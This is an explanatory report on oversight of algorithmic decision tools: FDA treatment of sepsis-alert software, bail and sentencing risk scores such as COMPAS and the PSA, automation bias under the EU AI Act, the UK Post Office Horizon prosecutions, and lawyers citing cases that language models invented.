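Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors. In the largest study of it, published in 2022, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), or about 19% lower in relative terms, among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

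The study compared patients whose TREWS alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts got a slow one or none, rather than comparing hospitals with and without TREWS. Quick responses may save lives because treatment starts sooner, but they may also be more common on well-staffed wards or for patients with typical symptoms, and those patients might have done better anyway. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences the researchers measured. The result fits the view that prompt attention to a correct alert helps, but it cannot show how many lives the software saved, since nobody knows how soon the same clinicians would have acted without it.

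Other research on sepsis alerts is encouraging but has a similar weakness. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of mortality and found that patients were 19% less likely to die where an alert system was used. Hospitals that introduce an alert often improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time, so the alert may not account for the whole reduction in deaths.

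### Why the software escaped review

American law requires FDA review for many medical devices, but in 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth condition, that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on it.

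The fourth condition treats the doctor as the safeguard, much as Boeing's safety assessment treated pilots. This is reasonable for a program that cites a guideline and lists the facts behind its recommendation, but harder to apply to a score that combines dozens of inputs, even though Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. In the Michigan test, the software also produced no alert for 1,709 sepsis cases, so a doctor who had come to rely on it would have had no recommendation to review.

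In 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and gave software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as an example of a device. Guidance is not binding, however, and MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) notes that many sepsis tools have run as general decision support without FDA review. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, complained that the guidance added conditions Congress had not written.

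The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026. Among other changes, it said it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and think it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment.

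The FDA still regulates some sepsis software despite the exemption. In May 2026 it cleared TREWS, which Bayesian Health now sells, as a device. According to Healthcare Dive, earlier authorised sepsis tools required a doctor to suspect sepsis first. But TREWS was in use long before it was cleared. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study based on interviews with 20 clinicians, describes a hospital where it had been running in the emergency department since about the end of 2017, more than eight years before the clearance.

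The clearance is also weaker than what many people understand by FDA approval. The maker of a new drug normally has to show in clinical trials that the drug works. TREWS went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Such clearance gives some assurance of safety and performance, but it does not establish that a system reduces deaths.

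A review in 2018 might not have stopped the Epic model either. Epic could have presented a large dataset and a respectable AUC. A reviewer would have had to ask how Epic had defined sepsis, from what point it had measured time, and whether the results held at other hospitals.

### Approving software that changes

A traditional device stays much the same after approval, but a hospital may need to retrain a sepsis model as its patients and treatments change. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*. In the plan, the maker describes which changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need another review.

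Such a plan could suit the second Epic model, which has different parameters at each organisation that retrains it. The FDA could hardly review every version, but it could approve one retraining method and a minimum standard that each version must meet on local patients. The maker would still have to choose the right standard. An approved plan that tested every update against billing codes would repeat the original error. The plans apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a device, so they would not cover a tool that falls within the exemption.

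### Who checks a model at each hospital

For an exempt tool, most of the checking falls to the hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without validating them internally. Hospitals that do check their models follow no fixed national timetable. The published examples of these checks come from large systems with their own researchers, which a small rural hospital is unlikely to have.

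Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, took unusual care before deciding whether to use the second Epic model. It retrained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits, then ran it for more than five months in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to anyone. Dutta and colleagues checked the model's performance week by week on 198,494 visits and found no decline. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model identified 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

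Silent testing also avoids a bias in measuring accuracy. Once alerts are live, they can prompt doctors to order blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers use those same orders to decide who had sepsis, so the alerts can look more accurate than they are. The four-site test had this problem, although sepsis rates at those hospitals did not change noticeably when the new version arrived.

Testing an alert once before launch is not enough, because conditions can change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35%, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the researchers did not measure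 accuracy. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. An annual audit would have come too late, but a weekly count of alerts takes little work and would have shown the rise. A count cannot detect missed cases, so hospitals would also need to review a sample of patients who had sepsis but triggered no alert.

### An "FDA for AI"

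Some researchers and policymakers want approval before use for the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to first put in place several measures that such a system would depend on, and then to consider it seriously. The proposal's main attraction is that developers would have to produce evidence before a model is used. With the sepsis model, Epic's customers and outside researchers had to discover the weaknesses after it was already in widespread use. Approval agencies also have some experience with AI. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had authorised more than 800 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024.

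In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as licensing that requires a minimum of prior experiments. They argue that it would fit the most advanced models poorly if governments applied it simplistically. The main objections are that the regulated product is hard to define, that some possible harms are too poorly understood to estimate their likelihood, that the risks can spread beyond the user, and that responsibility is divided among those who develop, adapt and deploy a model.

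The most important difficulty is defining the product, because a trial needs a specific product, a specific use and an outcome to measure. A sepsis alert has all three, but the outcome is contested. When Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the model's AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. A general-purpose model can be used both to summarise a patient's notes and to write software, and no single outcome covers both uses. A company that builds on the model can also change its instructions or connect it to new tools, which may alter its behaviour more than a small update to the model would.

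This argument is strong against a single certificate declaring a model safe for everything, but weaker against approval for a stated purpose. If a company sold a language model as a sepsis alarm, the FDA could assess it for that use, whatever else the model can do. A regulator could also test for a few specific dangers before release, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Passing that test would not show that the model is good at medicine, but the result would matter however customers use the model. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval, and thought that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of the problems.

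Supporters also need to say which kind of FDA review they mean. With drug-style trials, developers would have to provide evidence of benefit for each use, which would be slow and perhaps impossible for a model with thousands of uses. A version of the 510(k) route would be quicker, but each new model could be approved because it resembled the last one, even if small differences added up to a large increase in capability.

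Two laws that have taken effect since 2024 allow developers to release a new AI model without waiting for a regulator's approval. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. China comes closer to requiring approval before use. Under rules from 2023, companies whose public chatbots could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms, but those rules mostly cover what the chatbots say.

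## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

No regulator comparable to the FDA has to approve software that predicts reoffending before American courts adopt it. Many courts give judges a *risk score*, a numerical estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. Judges use these scores when setting bail and sometimes when sentencing. Bail often determines whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Studies in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin found that judges followed the scores in some cases and overrode them in others, often in a consistent pattern, although critics had worried that judges would always follow them.

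### How a judge gets a score

Designers of a risk score search the records of past defendants for facts that tended to precede missed hearings or new arrests, then give each fact a weight. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures funded, uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and its weights are public.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court hearing by adding up points. It adds one point if the defendant already had a charge pending and one if they have an earlier conviction. One missed hearing in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Having missed any hearings before then adds one point in total. A table converts the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. For example, a defendant with a pending charge, an earlier conviction and one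 recent missed hearing has four points, which gives a score of 4.

The judge also sees a recommendation, such as release without payment. This comes from a separate framework in which local officials decide what should happen at each score. Data can show how often people with a score of 4 miss hearings, but officials must decide how much risk justifies requiring payment.

COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe, uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score three risks from 1 to 10: pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Each score ranks the defendant against a comparison group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe treats the weights it gives the inputs as a trade secret.

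### The Loomis case

That secrecy led to the best-known American ruling on risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included high scores on all three COMPAS risk scales and a notice that the scores were not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

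Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. He said that he could not check its accuracy without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs, and that a prediction based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. He also objected that COMPAS took gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the score, and could argue that other information showed the score was wrong. This is only a partial answer, because he could check the number of arrests listed but not how much they affected his score. The court also accepted that a tool would misjudge both men and women if it ignored the difference in their reoffending rates.

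Judges in Wisconsin may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may use it to help assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, provided it is not the deciding factor. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because a judge who finds supervision unsafe will usually choose prison. Judges must also give reasons that support the sentence independently of the score.

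The court required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to list these limits and to include written warnings:

- Northpointe has used its trade-secret claim to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
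- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) called these "warning labels". Nobody appears to have compared Wisconsin sentences before and after the labels were introduced, and there are reasons to doubt they changed much. The judge who sentenced Loomis already had the most relevant warning. The state Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight, partly because he later said he would have passed the same sentence without it. He may well have been right, but people are poor judges of what influenced them, and nobody can check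 his claim.

The warnings also give a judge little to act on. A judge learns from them that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about race cannot tell whether to discount a particular defendant's score slightly or ignore it. Instructions failed to prevent automation bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed, which is further reason to doubt that the warnings work.

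Two justices wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that would be hard to enforce. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. Judges would then have to do more than read a warning, and an appeal court would have something to review. She also criticised her colleagues for refusing a brief from Northpointe, although they had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

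### Kentucky's recommendations

Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. A 2011 law required judges to consider the algorithms' scores. It also made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override the default if they gave a reason.

*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson, compares more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after a law required judges to consider risk scores when setting bail. If judges had always followed the recommendations based on these scores, about 90% of defendants would have been granted release without payment at the first decision, but only 29% were. The law changed the kind of bail judges set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly,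 and judges gradually returned to their old habits over the following years. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also increased. The law changed other parts of criminal justice too, so the scores may not account for all of these effects.

White defendants gained more than Black defendants statewide, largely because judges in mostly white rural areas changed their practice more than judges elsewhere. Once Stevenson accounted for regional trends, she found no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention.

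Kentucky judges already had scores before 2011, and the law added a lenient recommendation for moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones. The economist Alex Albright compared defendants on either side of that boundary, before and after the law, to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. According to Albright's slides, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in relative terms.

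Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the public may blame the judge, who can then point out that the state recommended release. A judge who jails someone unnecessarily rarely faces such criticism, because nobody can see that the person would not have committed a crime. Judges can follow the algorithm's recommendation more often to avoid blame without misreading any evidence, so this behaviour is not automation bias.

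Lenient recommendations did not help all defendants equally, because judges departed from them more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This comparison alone does not prove discrimination, since two people with the same score may still differ in ways that matter, such as the details of the alleged offence. But it shows that the same scores can lead to different outcomes for two groups when judges decide whether to follow them.

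### Virginia's young defendants

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep the lowest-risk non-violent offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In the working-paper version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores, and that judges used the scores less over time.

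Much of the departure concerned age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. A judge who overrides a high score for a 19-year-old may agree with the prediction but think a long sentence is undeserved. A researcher who measured only reoffending would count that decision as a mistake. The Wisconsin court similarly observed that COMPAS addresses treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, while sentencing also serves to punish and deter.

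*Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges' use of the scores varied widely and their opinions were divided. A defendant's chance of benefiting from a low score therefore depended partly on which judge heard the case. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded in a policy brief on both states that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

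### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in a randomised trial, which gives stronger evidence than a comparison over time. The trial covered first hearings held from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At these hearings, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to ask for cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), case numbers assigned in order of arrival determined which hearings got a score. In every case the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and time in the area.

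Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results after two years of follow-up. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. These were their decisions for defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime:

| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA | Difference (percentage points) |
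|---|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 45% | 58% | −13 |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% | +11 |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% | +2 |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but there was no significant difference in new criminal activity (28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% of those without it), missed hearings, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

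Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have distinguished poorly between defendants, since those with high scores for the risk of missing a hearing missed hearings only modestly more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without payment but not if released on low cash bail. If the choice between the two makes no difference to how the other 95% behave, even a perfect score could achieve little.

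The trial may slightly understate the tool's influence. The same commissioners handled hearings with and without the score, so habits they picked up from it could have affected their decisions in cases without it.

A related analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), used the Dane County experiment to test whether recommendations helped commissioners distinguish people who needed cash bail from those who did not. The recommendations did not measurably improve accuracy, and following the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than leaving the decision to the commissioners. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that local officials had left commissioners free to ignore the recommendations, a choice these results support.

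Dane County is also the best evidence here of a mild automation bias. Commissioners asked for cash bail from more of the people with high scores, although the scores apparently sorted people poorly. In Kentucky and Virginia, the larger problem for the reformers was that judges followed the recommendations too rarely and too unevenly. Warning judges not to trust the scores too much would not have helped there, and might have given them another reason to override lenient recommendations.

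### The fairness dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

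Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both groups, which is a form of *calibration*. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe's figures and ProPublica's can both be correct because the overall rate of recorded reoffending was about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

For example, suppose a tool labels 100 people in each of two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk reoffend, so the tool is equally calibrated for the two groups.

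| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| High label, and reoffend | 45 of 75 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Low label, and reoffend | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| False alarms: people who don't reoffend but have a high label | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Misses: people who reoffend but have a low label | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

A person who would not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high label in group A as in group B. Equalising the error rates would make the labels miscalibrated. If the tool gave a high label to 20% of non-reoffenders and missed 30% of reoffenders in both groups, 78% of people with a high label would reoffend in group A, but only 60% in group B.

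The general relationship is:

false-alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here *p* is the share of the group who reoffend, *v* is the share of people with a high label who reoffend, and *m* is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but different *p*, their false-alarm rates must differ unless every high label is correct, which makes *v* 1 and leaves no false alarms. In that case, if people with low labels also reoffend at the same rate in both groups, the miss rates can match only if the tool misses no reoffenders, so its predictions are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version of this result in 2016.

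ProPublica considers how likely the tool is to label a defendant dangerous when that person would not have reoffended. Northpointe considers what a score means to the judge who sees it. If the same score meant different things for Black and white defendants, the judge would have to take race into account to interpret it correctly. Each side describes a real form of unfairness, and improving the software cannot remove both while its predictions remain imperfect.

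The choice should depend on what the court does with the score. Calibration matters most if a high score leads to an offer of drug treatment, since the aim is to reach people who need it. If a high score leads to jail, false alarms put harmless people in jail, and the difference in error rates is much harder to accept. The data are also a problem for Northpointe's defence, because courts and police record arrests rather than crimes. If officers arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, a tool can be equally calibrated across racial groups for arrests but not for offending.

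### Automation bias as a legal duty in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

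The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and some tools that law-enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. A European court that used a tool like COMPAS would probably have to comply. It is less clear whether the Act covers a tool like the PSA, although its score could influence a judge just as much as a neural network's output. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and a clerk could calculate a PSA score by hand.

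These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

A duty on individual judges to guard against automation bias is difficult to enforce. Researchers can measure the bias in a laboratory because they know the right answer, so they can give people a wrong recommendation and count how many follow it. In court, a judge's decision to follow a score looks the same whether the judge weighed the evidence or just accepted the number, and nobody yet knows whether the defendant will reoffend. A provider might try to meet the awareness requirement with a training session and an on-screen notice, which would closely resemble the Loomis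 warnings.

Article 14 also treats the power to override as a safeguard. That power protects a defendant from a bad score. In Dane County, the commissioners' judgement was apparently better than the algorithm's. But in Kentucky, overrides also introduced racial differences in how defendants with the same score were treated. The article's wording on bias covers only excessive reliance, so a court could comply with it even if its judges ignored lenient recommendations for one group.

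The concept works better as a basis for institutional duties, because bias that nobody can prove in one case may be measurable across thousands. A court system could have judges record a provisional decision before seeing the score, to show how often the score changes their decisions. Such a record would have shown whether the score affected Loomis's sentence. The court system could also publish how often judges override recommendations, by direction and racial group, and include deliberately wrong scores in training exercises. Judges may object that such monitoring threatens their independence, which is a good reason to publish results by court rather than by judge. Article 14 does not explicitly require any of these measures, but regulators could treat them as evidence that a court's oversight is effective.

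## Unchecked computer output in court: the Post Office prosecutions and invented citations

Computer output that looks like fact has often had less scrutiny in court than risk scores, which judges know are predictions and can override. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of people who ran or worked in post offices because an accounting system showed money missing from their branches. Since 2023, lawyers and litigants in dozens of countries have cited judgments that language models invented. Anyone with a legal database can expose an invented judgment in a few minutes, but the people accused in the Post Office cases had almost no way to test the accounting system, because the Post Office and its supplier held the records of its faults.

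### How Horizon created shortfalls

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied. Staff entered each transaction at the counter, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The subpostmaster then counted what was there. If the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make it up.

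A software fault could therefore create a debt without any money leaving the branch. In 2015, someone at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland tried to confirm the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen appeared to freeze, and each further press of the key recorded the delivery again. The accounts showed four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so the branch seemed to have lost £24,000. The same fault had affected dozens of other branches. Fujitsu's engineers could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

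Subpostmasters had to sign off their accounts to keep trading. Some covered the shortfalls from their savings. Others entered a false cash figure to gain time, and the Post Office could then prosecute them for false accounting even without evidence that anyone had taken money. It brought most of the cases itself, so it was the investigator and prosecutor as well as the supposed victim. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000.

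### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this requirement burdensome and not very useful, partly because most computer errors were either obvious or came from wrong data. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. The courts then applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless the other side rebutted it with evidence (Harris, 2025).

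The presumption that a computer was working properly saves courts a lot of time, and requiring an engineer to testify about every phone bill would make few trials fairer. But a defendant can rebut the presumption only with some evidence of a malfunction, and in the Horizon cases that evidence was in Fujitsu's fault records. A subpostmaster who said the system must be wrong but could not say how had little evidence to offer a jury.

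The repealed requirement might not have protected the subpostmasters either. In 1993 the House of Lords had allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's computerised tills, so the Post Office could probably have met the old test with a witness who knew Horizon only as a user. It could also have called a Fujitsu engineer, as it did at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster whom the judge sent to prison while she was pregnant. The jury in that trial did not hear about a fault that Fujitsu had documented only weeks before.

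The Post Office received two clear warnings in July 2013. Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants it had hired, reported that defects had affected 76 branches. A barrister also advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of. People who had already been convicted did not learn of that advice until 2020.

### How the convictions fell

A group of 555 former subpostmasters finally got the evidence by suing. Their case, which Computer Weekly describes as a battle over Horizon's reliability, reached trial in 2018. In December 2019 the judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that faults had caused apparent shortfalls many times. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs.

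In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. Those 39 prosecutions had depended on Horizon. The court held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made a fair trial impossible, and that prosecuting at all had been an affront to justice. It upheld the other three convictions because it decided that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions.

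Individual appeals were slow, and many victims were old or wanted nothing more to do with the courts. In May 2024 Parliament therefore quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met conditions about the offence, the dates and the use of Horizon at the branch. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards. Legislatures rarely overturn verdicts, and ministers accepted that some guilty people might benefit, but by then the alternative was to leave hundreds of unsafe convictions standing for years.

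A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarises the volume's recommendations on compensation and its account of the human impact, which Williams called "disastrous". According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, Williams found that Post Office bosses maintained the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

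Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gives September 2026 as the earliest date for the rest of the report and describes even that as unlikely. Police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges. Lloyd reports that more than £1.7 billion had gone to 14,000 people by 30 September 2026. The government has announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon.

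### Whether to change the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on the presumption. The call closed that April without changing the law, and the presumption stands until Parliament or the courts replace it.

DIGIT reports that the government attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which gives it a reason to be cautious about changing the presumption that computers work correctly. If the Post Office had handed over the fault records, defendants could have rebutted that presumption. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, argued that the burden should move to prosecutors and software developers because the subpostmasters had been unable to rebut the presumption and prove their innocence.

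The Post Office broke disclosure duties that already existed, so a new burden of proof would not have made it honest. But the legal presumption that computers work correctly also made it easy to prosecute without investigating whether the computer was wrong. In 2020, the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of lawyers and computer scientists suggested a compromise in which the party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, audits and change records. The court would demand fuller proof only if those raised a doubt. This would take little work for well-run systems, though it would still depend on that party disclosing honestly.

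A reform could also fail because of how it defines computer evidence. EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, reports that the ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Horizon did both, recording what staff entered at the counter and then calculating what the branch ought to hold. A prosecutor could plausibly have described its accounts as recorded data, and a reform that allowed this argument would not cover the case that prompted it.

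### How a language model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviated series, a page, a court and a year. A model that has processed many of them can produce one that fits both the pattern and the argument, although no such case exists. Unless the model is connected to a database, it doesn't check the citation against a list of real cases. It usually gets famous judgments right because they appear so often in the training text. It is less reliable on obscure ones, which appear rarely and are often what a lawyer with an unusual problem needs.

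*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. A passenger was suing an airline over an injury, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to answer the airline's motion to dismiss the claim. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, the passenger's lawyers supplied purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer that it was. This did not verify the case, because the model produced the answer in the same way as the citation.

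The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had avoided learning the truth and misled the court after others raised the problem.

Legal research companies now sell tools that search a database of real cases and then have a model write an answer from the results. This makes invented cases less likely, but the tool can still retrieve the wrong case or misstate the right one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. Those rates are much higher than the rate of invented cases because they include answers that cited a real source for something it did not support. They also come from products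 on sale in 2024, so they are a poor guide to current ones. The risk remains, however. In *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a tool sold to the legal profession, and the court warned that errors could occur even with tools from trusted legal companies.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, had identified 2,334 cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at about 712.

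Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which the court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it. He leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and allegations that no court accepted. The total therefore doesn't measure how often AI-assisted documents contain errors, because nobody knows how many such documents there are.

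The database also includes cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed it in October 2026 and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, and where there was a financial award, the median was $3,000. Lawyer entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

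The worldwide count may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models, but some of it is probably due to delays in finding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 after the end of 2025, so around 230 additions seem to be older decisions that he found late. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. In Canada, Droit-inc's separate count, *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), shows no fall yet, with 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 in 2026 up to September, most of them involving people without a lawyer.

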